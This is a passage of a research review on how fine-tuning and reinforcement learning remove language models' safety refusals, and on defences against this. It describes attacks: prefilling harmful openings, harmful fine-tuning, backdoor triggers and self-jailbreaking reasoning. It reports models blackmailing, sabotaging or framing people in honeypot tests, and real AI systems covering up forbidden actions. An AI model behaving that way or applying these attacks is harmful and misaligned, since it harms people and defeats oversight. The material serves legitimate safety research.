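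Kabir and Tiganj's contrast between RL and SFT is less secure than their finding that RL left the models' judgements intact. They tested two small models, with one training run for each method. The training was also unequal, because SFT made larger updates to the weights. They could either stop SFT early, when the model complied less than after RL, or continue until it did more damage. Some of the damage they attribute to imitation may therefore come from their training settings. They also point out that similarity scores and repairs along one direction cannot establish whether a model's representation of safety has survived.

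### How far the answers move

Liu and colleagues also found that RL changed the models less overall than SFT did, but they measured the change in the models' outputs. They calculated the KL divergence from the original model and the entropy of the answers, which is higher when the answers are more varied.

| Model | KL, harmful requests | KL, ordinary tasks | Entropy, harmful requests | Entropy, ordinary tasks |
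|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 2.63 | 1.98 |
| After SFT | 0.18 | 0.13 | 2.96 | 2.36 |
| After RL | 0.03 | 0.02 | 3.15 | 2.51 |

The divergence after RL was about a sixth of that after SFT, even though the RL training had no KL penalty. Liu and colleagues argue that RL adjusts tendencies the model already has, while SFT forces it to fit a small set of answers written by another model.

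A divergence of 0.03 seems too small for a model that has gone from refusing almost everything to refusing almost nothing. Suppose training raises the probability of a fully harmful answer from 1.79% to 96.86%, the rates for Llama-3-8B. Over whole answers, the divergence must then be at least

0.9686 × ln(0.9686/0.0179) + 0.0314 × ln(0.0314/0.9821) ≈ 3.8

The reported figure is therefore probably an average per token. At 0.03 per token, a 300-token answer would have a total divergence of 9, which is easily enough. A few tokens can also change a lot while the average stays this low.

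Other researchers have found the same difference between RL and SFT on harmless tasks. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that a task usually has many solutions, and that on-policy RL tends towards those closest to the starting model because it learns from that model's own answers. SFT can move a model any distance, depending on the examples. They also found that a model forgets more of its earlier abilities the further it moves. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) confirmed that GRPO led to smaller shifts and less forgetting than SFT, but the correlation between the size of the shift and forgetting was only 0.52, so the shift would account for about a quarter of the variation in forgetting.

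The small KL divergence helps explain why models keep most of their abilities after harmful RL. It is weaker evidence that they can still recognise harm, because KL divergence compares outputs, not activations. A small shift in outputs can also accompany a thorough loss of safety. Liu and colleagues mapped how safely each model behaves at nearby settings of its weights, and found that the safe region was smaller after SFT and had almost disappeared after RL.

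### Lower harm ratings in Gemma

Russinovich and colleagues found that RL changed a model's judgement as well as its behaviour. They asked Gemma-3-12B to rate the harmfulness of 100 SORRY-Bench requests from 0 to 9, before and after RL on the single request for fake news. They scored each request by averaging the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. The mean score fell from 7.97 to 5.96, with 93% of the requests scoring lower than before and 3% higher. They suggest that the training changed a general notion of harmfulness that the model applies to every category.

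The model still did not rate the requests as harmless, since 5.96 is in the upper half of the scale. All 100 requests came from a harmful set, so these ratings don't show whether its ratings of harmless requests fell too. If those fell by a similar amount, the model could still tell the two kinds apart as well as before and would only be using the scale differently.

The researchers also studied a different model, Gemma-2-9B, estimating a group of four refusal directions, called a refusal subspace, before and after RL. The average angle between the two subspaces was 29.2 degrees. Two unrelated subspaces in a space with thousands of dimensions would be almost perpendicular, so the new subspace still had much in common with the old one. Some of the difference may be measurement error, because each estimate came from only 162 prompts.

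They then intervened in the original model as it answered 42 harmful requests.

| Change to the original model's activations | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Remove its own refusal subspace | 28.6% |
| Remove the subspace found after RL | 61.9% |
| Remove its own and add the one found after RL | 47.6% |

Replacing the original subspace with the one found after RL restored some refusals, though the increase from 28.6% to 47.6% amounts to only eight requests. These results are consistent with the partial repairs in Qwen and Llama. In both studies, RL altered the refusal mechanism but left much of it in place. The studies differ only on whether the model's stated judgement of harm also changed.

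### What could reconcile the results

Both findings may be correct for the models tested. Russinovich and colleagues trained Gemma on one prompt with a small KL penalty, while Kabir and Tiganj trained Qwen and Llama on 64 prompts without one. One study also asked for a general rating of harmfulness, which leaves the model to decide what the numbers mean, while the other asked about policy, which refers to a rule. Training that changes how a model answers could also lower its harmfulness rating without changing the activations that represent harm, because the rating is itself an answer.

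Measurements at more than one point in the prompt can help separate these possibilities. Cao, Lyu and colleagues took such measurements in 138 models that they had trained by SFT on ordinary data, such as general instructions and mathematics problems (*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, 2026). This training raised compliance with harmful requests by at least ten percentage points in 84 of the models.

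For each original model, the researchers fitted a probe, a simple formula that uses the model's activations to classify a request as harmful or harmless. After training the model, they applied the probe again without refitting it. To measure how well it still worked, they divided the gap between its average scores for harmful and harmless requests by the spread of the scores, then compared the result with the original model's value.

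At the last token of the request, every trained model kept between 97% and 113% of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the last token of the template, just before the answer, the models that now refused less kept a median of 38%, compared with 87% for the others. The harmful requests that a model answered had moved furthest towards the harmless side. So these models still represented the harm in a request after reading it, but less strongly when they began to reply.

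Cao and colleagues did not test RL, but if harmful RL has the same effect, Gemma's activations would still mark a request as harmful, and its lower ratings would arise later, as it formed an answer. Their probes worked less well on requests from other collections, where the models that refused less kept a median of 84% of the separation at the end of the request. Probes also can't show whether a model uses the information they find in its activations.

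To settle the question, researchers could train Gemma, Qwen and Llama with the same harmful RL, several times each, and apply probes fitted to the original models at the end of the request and the end of the template. They would also need to ask every model both kinds of question about harmful and harmless requests. If RL erases the distinction between these requests, the probe at the end of the request should fail and the models' ratings of the two should converge. If RL only disconnects the distinction from behaviour, that probe should keep working while the one at the end of the template weakens. To test whether the trained models can still act on the harm signal, researchers could then strengthen it and see whether refusals return.

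## What makes safety training shallow or deep?

Safety training is often shallow in that it mainly changes the first few words of an answer. This explains much of why harmful SFT works so quickly, but probably only part of what harmful RL does, because RL scores whole answers and can reward a change anywhere in them. Researchers also call safety training deep if it survives further training, makes a model reason about harm, or carries over to unfamiliar situations. Safety training can be deep in one of these senses but not in others.

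### The first few words

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) calls safety alignment shallow if it changes the pretrained model's probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of an answer, just enough to start a basic refusal. It calls alignment deep if the model can still recover after an answer has begun harmfully.

The probability of a harmful answer is the probability that the answer opens harmfully multiplied by the probability that the model then continues harmfully. Suppose safety training cuts the chance of a harmful opening to 1 in 1,000 but leaves a 90% chance that the model will continue from such an opening. The model then gives harmful answers 0.09% of the time and would look very safe in an ordinary test. But if something other than the model supplies the harmful opening, the rate is 90%.

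Qi and colleagues tested how much the opening of an answer matters, using pretrained versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, which had no safety training. They began each answer with the start of a refusal and let the model continue. GPT-4 graded the answers to 330 harmful requests on a five-point scale, and only answers with the highest grade counted as harmful.

| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B, harmful answers | Gemma-7B, harmful answers |
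|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Opening their answers with a five-word apology made the pretrained models about as safe as the chat versions, which gave harmful answers 0% and 2.1% of the time without the added opening. Models learn in pretraining that text beginning with this kind of apology usually goes on to decline. Safety training can therefore produce refusals just by making such openings likely. The chat version of Llama-2-7B began 96.1% of its answers to the harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

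The researchers then checked whether the chat models differed from the pretrained ones anywhere else. They took harmful answers written by another model and, at each position, calculated the KL divergence between the chat and pretrained models' next-token probabilities. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on, so once a harmful answer was under way, the chat models predicted much the same words as models with no safety training.

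Someone who controls the start of a chat model's answer can therefore make a harmful answer more likely. Qi and colleagues supplied the first tokens of a harmful answer and let the models continue. As they supplied more tokens, the rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%.

Harmful SFT also affects the start of an answer most. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and measured the gradient for each token, which determines how training changes the weights. The gradients were largest for the first few tokens because the model gave compliant openings a very low probability. After six updates, the attack success rate had risen from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the model's probabilities had changed most at the start of the answer.

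### Why training concentrates on the opening

Qi and colleagues suggest that neither SFT nor RL normally teaches a model what to do in the middle of a harmful answer. In SFT, people do not write example answers that begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. In RL, the model writes its own answers, and once it has learned to open with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening that a low score could correct.

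*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) explains mathematically why SFT and DPO produce shallow alignment. A pretrained model tends to continue a text in the way it began, so after "I cannot" the rest of a refusal is already likely. Most of the learning signal therefore falls on the tokens that start the refusal. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also finds that the signal weakens later in the answer. It treats shallow alignment as unfinished training and proposes a method to complete the training at those later positions.

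This work shows where safety training changes a model's output most, but the model may also change in ways these measurements miss. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, concludes that the evidence fits shallow alignment in selected models and settings. It does not find that post-training affects only style, or that safety as a whole is just a filter added at the end.

### Teaching a model to recover

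Qi and colleagues' first remedy was to train Llama-2-7B-Chat on answers to 256 harmful requests that start harmfully and then turn into refusals. In half of the training cases, the harmful part was 1 to 100 tokens long, and in the rest the refusal began at once. They also included harmless requests paired with the model's own earlier answers, to keep it helpful.

| Test | Original model | After recovery training |
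|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG triggers | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Worst answer across many sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| SFT on 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% |
| SFT that plants a hidden trigger, trigger present | 90.9% | 80.0% |

The tests in the first four rows kept the model's weights fixed, and recovery training helped in all of them. It reduced general quality only slightly, with the model's win rate in comparisons with an older OpenAI model falling from 51.8% to 49.5%. The 40-token test used a harmful opening within the range of lengths covered in training, so it does not show how the model would respond to a much longer one.

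Recovery training gave much weaker protection against harmful SFT. The model still gave harmful answers to more than half of the test requests, and the hidden trigger worked nearly as well as before. So a model can learn to recover from a harmful opening and still stop refusing harmful requests after a small amount of further training.

### Protecting the opening during training

The second remedy left the model as it was and changed the fine-tuning. For each token in a training example, let p₀ be its probability under the original chat model and p its probability under the model in training. Qi and colleagues multiplied the usual update for that token by

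w = 2 / (1 + (p/p₀)^β)

At the start of training, p equals p₀, so w is 1 and the update is normal. As training makes the token more likely, w shrinks, and faster when β is larger. Once a token is ten times as likely as it was originally, a β of 2 reduces the update to about 2% of its normal size, while a β of 0.1 leaves it at 89%. The researchers used larger values of β for the first five tokens and 0.1 for the rest, so the model could learn new content but could not easily change how its responses began.

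With this constraint, SFT on the 100 harmful examples produced an attack success rate of 4.6% in Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with 88.9% without it. In Gemma-1.1-7B, the rate was 1.9% with the constraint and 81.6% without it. The models still learned ordinary tasks, although Llama scored lower on school mathematics than it did after normal SFT (37.4% compared with 41.7%).

Comparisons with other settings support the focus on early tokens. When the researchers used the weak setting for every token, the rate of harmful answers was 86.2%. With the strong setting for every token, the rate fell to 0.5%, but the model solved only 2.1% of the mathematics problems.

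The defence also needed a gradual start to training. Without one, training on the harmful examples raised the attack success rate to 29.1%, and training on another data set, which taught the model to identify as totally obedient, raised it to 69.6%. A commercial service could apply the constraint to every customer's training job, but someone who downloads an open-weight model can leave it out.

### Moving the safety decision

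Later researchers have used shallow alignment as a defence. In *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began all 50 of its refusals of harmful requests with "I", and 96% of them with "I cannot fulfill". Their method draws the first token of each answer from the tokens that usually open the model's refusals, which makes a refusal more likely without retraining. Because the method fixes only the first token, the model can still answer harmless requests.

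In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) moved the decision to comply or refuse out of the reply's opening words. Their model first assesses what the user wants and whether helping could cause harm, then writes down its decision, and only then replies. They trained it with GRPO, rewarding it when the written decision matched the conversation's known label, harmful or harmless, so they needed no judge model. The attacks in the study spread a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages.

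| Model | Safe replies, original | With the new instructions only | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.9% | 66.3% | 90.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.1% | 71.8% | 93.4% |

A side effect was a large increase in unnecessary refusals. On one test that measures them, Qwen3-8B's refusal rate rose from 15.6% to 56.8%, and Llama's from 30.0% to 54.4%. Ma and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as modest, which seems an understatement when both models refuse more than half of the requests in such a test.

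RL changed the models' probabilities throughout the assessment, most of all around the decision, but much less in the reply. To test whether the decision controlled the reply, the researchers replaced the decision with one they chose. When they forced a decision to refuse, even the models without RL gave only safe replies. When they forced a decision to comply, the models without RL became much less safe, but the RL-trained models remained much safer than them. So RL had also changed how the models wrote their replies.

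The protection was still shallow in Qi and colleagues' sense. Ma and colleagues forced a decision to refuse and then supplied the first tokens of a harmful reply. Trained Llama resisted up to a point as the supplied text grew longer, but trained Qwen3 did only slightly better than the untrained version. Ma and colleagues designed the method for attackers who control only the user's messages, and tested it with conversations, supplied text and repeated sampling. They did not report how well it withstands harmful RL.

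A different approach spreads the effect of safety training over the whole answer. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains models to reason about safety. It reports that KL divergence from the starting model stays high throughout answers to safety-related requests but low on general ones. This suggests deeper safety training by Qi and colleagues' measure. But KL divergence only measures how much the later words changed, so the answers must be tested to find out whether they became safer.

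### How much this explains about harmful RL

Shallow alignment may help explain why harmful RL on one request affects a model's responses to so many others. If a model opens nearly all its refusals in the same few ways, training that makes those openings less likely when it is asked for a fake news article could also make them less likely when it is asked for help with malware or fraud. This would fit the finding that a single refusal direction inside a model affects many kinds of request.

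But RL does not have to change the opening words of a response first. In Cao's example of the WiFi request, harmful RL first taught the model to add harmless tips after its refusal. Similarly, if a constraint kept the opening words fixed, an answer that began with an apology and then gave harmful help would still score higher than a complete refusal, so RL could reinforce such answers if the model ever wrote them.

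Harmful answers might be rare at first. In tests by Qi and colleagues, neither chat model produced a harmful answer when its response began with a refusal. A strong constraint on the opening could therefore slow harmful RL, or stop it if the model never produced a harmful answer to reinforce. Liu and colleagues tried a KL penalty during harmful RL, but it applied to the whole answer and not especially to the opening, so their result does not settle whether such a constraint would work.

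Qi and colleagues used only SFT for further training in their tests, so they did not show how well either remedy would resist harmful RL. The direct test would apply harmful RL to their recovery-trained model and to an ordinary chat model with its opening tokens protected. Liu and colleagues report only a small average shift, which could come from large changes to a few opening words or from slight changes throughout. Researchers could distinguish these by measuring the KL divergence at each position after harmful RL.

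### Rare answers and small changes to the weights

Safety training can also be called deep if it makes harmful answers extremely improbable. This matters because RL can make a one-in-a-thousand answer the usual one much more easily than a one-in-a-billion answer. Recovery training seems to help here too, since it cut the rate of harmful answers across many sampling settings from 54.9% to 11.3%. But a model can have one kind of depth without the other. A model that starts harmfully once in a billion answers, and then always continues, is very safe in ordinary use but cannot recover.

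Safety training can also be deep or shallow in terms of the model's weights. The safety basin is the region of weight settings around a model in which it still behaves safely. Liu and colleagues' map shows a large basin around the original model, but this did not prevent the attack. Such a map covers only two of the billions of dimensions in the weight space, so a model can stay safe when its weights change in the mapped directions but become unsafe when training moves them in a different direction.

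Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that this fragility comes from elasticity, a model's tendency to move back towards its pretrained behaviour when trained further. They attribute this tendency to the fact that pretraining uses far more data than safety training.

Harmful RL seems to make models more compliant with harmful requests than they were before safety training. After Liu and colleagues' training, Llama-3-8B gave fully harmful answers to 94.67% of one set of requests. On the same requests and with the same threshold, Qi and colleagues measured 68.6% for pretrained Llama-2-7B and 85.4% for pretrained Gemma-7B. The comparison is rough because the models and judges differ, but a reward for harm favours compliance even beyond the pretrained level.

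### Reasoning about harm

Reasoning partly protected Qwen3-8B from harmful RL in Liu and colleagues' experiments, where the attack success rate was 69.71% with reasoning on and 91.51% with it off.

Part of the difference may come from slower learning rather than ethics because, as Liu and colleagues note, long reasoning can dilute the reward signal. Reasoning also doesn't protect every model. GPT-OSS-20B reasons before it answers, but after RL on a single request it stopped refusing most of the requests it had refused before.

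In *AlphaAlign*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used RL to encourage models to reason about safety. They asked models to assess each request before answering, and rewarded them for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. A separate reward favoured high-quality answers to harmless requests. The method needed only "harmful" and "harmless" as safety labels, and fewer than 200 RL steps. The table compares it with SFT on plain refusals. PAIR is a jailbreak in which another model repeatedly rewrites the request.

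| Model | Training | PAIR success | GCG success | Harmless requests handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Original | 67.7% | 49.0% | 88.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Plain refusals | 11.5% | 5.8% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | AlphaAlign | 4.6% | 0.8% | 91.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 44.4% | 11.0% | 96.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Plain refusals | 0.2% | 0.6% | 87.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AlphaAlign | 0.2% | 0.0% | 93.1% |

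In the smaller model, AlphaAlign did better than plain refusals in every column. In the larger one, plain refusals already stopped nearly all of these two attacks, and AlphaAlign mainly reduced unnecessary refusals. Another set of jailbreaks succeeded 0.3% of the time against AlphaAlign, compared with 3.6% against plain refusals.

Zhang and colleagues also used RL with only the safety reward on a pretrained 3-billion-parameter model. Early in training, the model recognised harmful requests in its reasoning, although nobody had shown it examples of such reasoning. They conclude that pretraining had given it a latent awareness of safety. So RL can bring out a latent tendency to refuse or a latent ability to do harm, depending on the reward.

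Their evidence that this alignment is deep is weaker. After training, the model gave more probability to words such as "illegal" early in its answers. This shows that the model writes more about harm, but not that the writing determines its answer. The reward checked only the format and the final answer, so the content of the reasoning could vary freely. The experiments tested harmful requests and jailbreaks, but did not test whether the safety reasoning would survive harmful RL.

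Written reasoning may also become a poorer guide to how a model decides. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A capable model might consider the harm in a request without mentioning it, or write about harm while other factors determine its answer.

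### Good conduct in new situations

An agent can do harm that nobody asked for, so refusing harmful requests is only part of safety. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of harm at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. They used honeypots, which are fictional situations that tempt a model to misbehave. In these situations, the model could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

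Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests. After training on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well, the rate was still 15%. When the example answers also discussed the ethical reasons for the assistant's choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more data of this kind it fell to about 1%.

Very different examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice, worked just as well with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The model trained on them also did best on a separate automated assessment of misaligned behaviour, ahead of the models trained on honeypots. This is good evidence that the training taught something broader than how to pass the test. The quality of the advice was essential. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote the answers to fit Anthropic's principles, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

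Narrower safety training can be shallow, meaning that it generalizes poorly to situations unlike those it covered. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like the honeypots, and its blackmail rate was near zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and on stories about AI systems that behave well. Training on a large collection of these texts reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail or similar temptations, so this is further evidence that principles can carry over to new situations.

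Lindsey is less optimistic about how well this works in general. He writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also mentions real incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. The two accounts, both from Anthropic, are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues show in experiments on older Claude models that some training data generalises much better than other data, while Lindsey describes what the company's training has often achieved in practice.

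Good generalisation is of limited use if later training removes it. Kutasov and colleagues found that their gains lasted through ordinary RL, and that alignment kept improving. Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes fixes developed by AI agents, but acknowledges that nobody tested whether the gains would persist after extensive RL on other tasks. Harmful RL would be a harder test than either of these kinds of training, because it would directly reward the model for abandoning what it had learned.

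## Does reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks weaken safety too?

Reinforcement learning (RL) on ordinary tasks can weaken safety, and the damage depends largely on which behaviour is rewarded. Chat models trained by RL to solve mathematics problems or write code still refused nearly as many harmful requests as before. But models often learned to flatter users, break rules or cheat on tests when doing so earned reward, even though nobody had intended to teach them this. The evidence looks more contradictory than it is because many of the models that stopped refusing harmful requests after harmless reasoning training had been trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) rather than RL.

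### Mathematics and code

The most reassuring results come from *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, in which researchers at Amazon tested six Qwen2.5 models trained by RLVR on mathematics or code, and two trained by SFT on worked solutions. They gave each model, and the version it started from, 1,418 harmful requests from five collections. A classifier marked each answer as harmful or not. On average, the share of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points after RL and rose by 24.8 points after SFT.

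These averages mix safety-trained chat models with base models. The table separates them, combining the five collections in proportion to their size.

| Starting model | Further training | Harmful answers before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, chat | RL on mathematics | 9.8% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, chat | SFT (OpenThinker) | 9.8% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, chat | SFT (s1.1) | 9.8% | 44.1% |
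| Qwen2.5-7B, chat | RL on mathematics | 14.5% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, chat | RL on code | 14.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | RL on mathematics | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, base | RL on mathematics, GRPO | 59.8% | 51.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, base | RL on mathematics, REINFORCE++ | 59.8% | 39.4% |

The average rate of harmful answers fell after RL only because of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which answered most harmful requests before RL and so had little safety to lose. In all three chat models, harmful answers became slightly more common. The largest rise, in the 32-billion-parameter model, was 57 extra harmful answers, probably too many to be due to chance. RL did far less damage than SFT, but the claim that it maintains safety is a little too strong.

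The SFT models had also learned much more. On a difficult mathematics exam, the 32-billion-parameter chat model scored 13.3% before training and 16.7% after RL, compared with 53.3% and 60.0% after the two kinds of SFT. The researchers stopped RL early, and the model seems to have changed little in any respect. We can't tell from this comparison whether RL would still have weakened safety so little if the model had learned as much from it. The 7-billion-parameter base model did improve a lot with RL, from 64.6% to 78.2% on a set of competition problems, and its harmful answers rose only slightly. However, it had no safety training that RL could have undone.

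### What the proof assumes

The Amazon researchers also prove that RLVR can leave safety unchanged under two assumptions. They treat a model as choosing one of a finite number of paths to an answer, such as a particular line of reasoning, and then writing it out. They assume that each path has a fixed chance of success, g, and a fixed chance of being safe, s, so that training changes only how often the model takes each path. By the formula given earlier for RL with a KL penalty of weight β, each path's probability changes in proportion to

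w = exp(g/β)

The model's safety rate then changes by

Cov(s, w) / E[w]

where the covariance and the mean are calculated over the starting model's paths. The other assumption is that success and safety are statistically independent. In that case the covariance is zero and the safety rate stays where it was.

Suppose half of a model's paths succeed and 90% of its answers are safe. If the successful paths are as safe as the others, moving all the probability onto them leaves the safety rate at 90%. If the successful paths are safe 80% of the time and the unsuccessful ones 100% of the time, moving all the probability onto the successful paths lowers the rate to 80%.

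The researchers argue that independence holds when the reward is zero outside the target task. A reward for correct sums is zero for every answer to a request about fraud, so it does not favour compliance over refusal. But the formula treats every prompt separately, whereas a neural network uses the same weights for all of them. When Russinovich and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B on one request for fake news, its answers about malware changed too. Training with a reward that is zero for harmful requests could therefore still change how the model answers them, and only experiments can show whether it does.

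The proof also shows that when independence fails, the safety rate can change by at most the square root of the χ² divergence, another measure of how far the trained model has moved from the starting one. But this limit is of little use when the KL penalty is weak. The researchers set β at 0.0001 for the smaller models and 0.001 for the larger one, and at such values the ideal model puts almost all its probability on the most successful paths. For a problem that the starting model solves half the time, the limit is then 1, which would allow safety to fall from 100% to zero.

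### Models that argue themselves out of refusing

Yong and Bach (2026) report much greater damage from training on harmless tasks in *Self-Jailbreaking*. They gave nine reasoning models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, without any jailbreak. The reasoning models gave harmful answers 60% to 95% of the time, compared with less than 5% for the models they were built from.

In many cases, the model's written reasoning included an excuse for helping. When asked for a plan to steal customers' card details from a shop, one model wrote that this was a serious crime, then that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, though nothing in the request suggested this, and gave a plan. Other models wrote that a request was for a story, or that the user might live somewhere with different laws. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking, and it accounted for 20% to 60%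 of the harmful answers, depending on the model.

Most of this evidence is about SFT. Five of the nine models had only SFT: three s1.1 models and two that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of R1. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-reasoning had both SFT and RL, and Yong and Bach list a small Qwen3 coding model's training as unknown. They list the other two as trained by RL alone, but one of these, Nvidia's Nemotron, started from one of the DeepSeek models, which had already been through SFT. The other, UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL, is not a clean test of what RL does to safety training either, because Yong and Bach don't specify whether it started from the base or the chat version of Qwen3.

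The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both tested s1.1-32B, an SFT model, and found that it no longer refused many harmful requests. Yong and Bach also set a lower threshold for harm, counting an answer as harmful if it contained even one non-trivial detail about how to carry out the request. The Amazon study instructed its classifier to ignore vague answers.

The reasoning models could still recognise harm. When Yong and Bach asked three of them to classify the same requests as safe or unsafe, the models were right at least 95% of the time. To see what the excuses did, the researchers measured s1.1-7B's activations along one direction for compliance and another for perceived harm. After a sentence containing an excuse, the compliance score rose by 3.1 on average and the harm score fell by 2.9. When they had the model rewrite the sentence until it contained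 no excuse, neither score changed much. Strengthening the harm signal straight after an excuse restored many refusals. So a model can first recognise the harm in a request and then weaken its own signal of harm as it reasons.

A small amount of safety data largely fixed the problem. The s1.1-7B model had learned from 1,000 worked examples in science and mathematics. Yong and Bach added 50 examples of careful reasoning about harmful requests and repeated the training from the beginning. Harmful answers on StrongREJECT fell from 80.2% to 4.9%, with no loss of reasoning ability, and a Llama model's rate fell from 81.7% to 8.1%. On a separate collection of jailbreaks, the rate for s1.1-7B fell from 90.7% to 19.7%. The excuses still appeared in the reasoning behind about 37% of the model's safe answers, but the model refused anyway. Yong and Bach tried this remedy only with SFT, so it is not known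 how long the effect of 50 examples would last during RL.

### Users who want bad advice

Training on mathematics does not reward harmful behaviour, but training on users' approval might. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 chat models to please simulated users. The models had 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and came from the Qwen1.5, Gemma, Llama and Yi families.

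Half of the users wanted encouragement in something harmful or agreement with their politics, while the other half were open to sound advice or wanted a balanced answer. A Llama model predicted how satisfied each user would be with an answer, and GRPO used that prediction as the reward. GPT-4.1-mini separately rated the answers from 1 to 10 for how far they encouraged the harmful behaviour or took the user's political side. The researchers measured exploitation as the largest gap during training between the ratings for the two groups. A model that gave everyone equally bad advice would have no gap, so this measures whether a model learns to pick out the users who will reward harmful or partisan answers.

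| Setting | What could win approval | Correlation between model size and exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| A therapy chatbot | Encouraging an existing problem, such as heavy drinking | −0.84 |
| A general chatbot giving advice | Encouraging a harmful activity the user has not yet tried | +0.81 |
| A general chatbot discussing politics | Agreeing with the user's views | +0.72 |

These are rank correlations, so +1 would mean that a larger model always exploited users more. Larger models were safer as therapists but less safe in the other two settings. The political result is the least robust, since leaving out one model could reduce the correlation to 0.12.

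The therapy and advice settings are very similar, so the researchers changed the advice setting step by step to find out why the effect of model size reversed. Telling the model that it was a therapy chatbot removed the link between larger size and more exploitation. The correlation came close to the one in the therapy setting only after the researchers also stated outright that some users were vulnerable and removed differences in writing style between these users and the others. They conclude that larger models respond better to explicit reasons for caution but are also better at noticing when a user is fishing for approval.

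Eshuijs and colleagues trained the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Qwen1.5-7B in the same way to test whether the protection in the therapy setting came from size or from safety training. Both exploited users about as much as the smallest chat models did, while chat models of their own size showed little or no exploitation, so size alone was not enough. Safety training is the most likely source of the protection, but chat models have also learned to follow instructions, and the instruction to act as a therapist affected the results. The researchers didn't test base models in the two settings where larger chat models behaved worse.

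### On-policy learning as a buffer

Eshuijs and colleagues argue that on-policy RL preserves a safety buffer, because if safety training has made harmful advice very rare, RL seldom has any to reinforce. The model does write safe answers that users like, and RL makes those more common. SFT, however, can train the model on answers it would almost never write itself, so the rarity of harmful advice in its own answers gives no protection.

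This fits the Amazon results and the finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that on-policy RL tends to move a model less than SFT does. But Eshuijs and colleagues trained no models by SFT, so their experiments support only the RL half of the comparison. They also point out that the buffer depends on how the trainer selects answers. Williams and colleagues had earlier collected 160 conversations at a time and trained on the ten best and ten worst. With that method, a harmful answer that appeared once in 160 conversations could have a large effect if it scored well, whereas GRPO compares only a few answers to the same prompt.

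The buffer can also fail partway through training. The Qwen model with 4 billion parameters showed no exploitation in the therapy setting for the first half of its training. Exploitation then rose sharply and ended higher than in the two smallest models. The model's early answers had shown no sign of this, and a sample of 100 answers from each model before training did not reliably predict which models would later exploit users. A sample of that size can easily miss rare behaviour. Harmful advice with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has about a 10% chance of appearing in 100 answers. Each training run produced 3,000 answers, half of them for users who would reward such advice, so even if the probability never rose, the chance of at least one harmful answer among those 1,500 would be about 78%.

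If on-policy learning protects models, the reward explains why harmful RL, which is also on-policy, still removes refusals so effectively. The simulated users allowed harm but did not require it. In both advice settings, for example, answers that asked the user questions tended to score higher, so a model could improve its score without encouraging anything harmful. When the reward is for harmful compliance, a safe answer can never earn a top score. Most harmful RL also gives partial credit, so a buffer that works by making harmful answers rare can slow it, but offers little protection once those answers appear and outscore everything else.

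Eshuijs and colleagues calculated that harmfulness ratings alone could explain 5% of the variation in reward for therapy, 29% for advice and 65% for politics. Larger models were safer only in therapy, where harm was least related to reward. This doesn't prove that the reward caused the difference, because the models wrote fewer harmful answers as therapists, and that alone could have lowered the therapy figure.

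### When breaking a rule pays more

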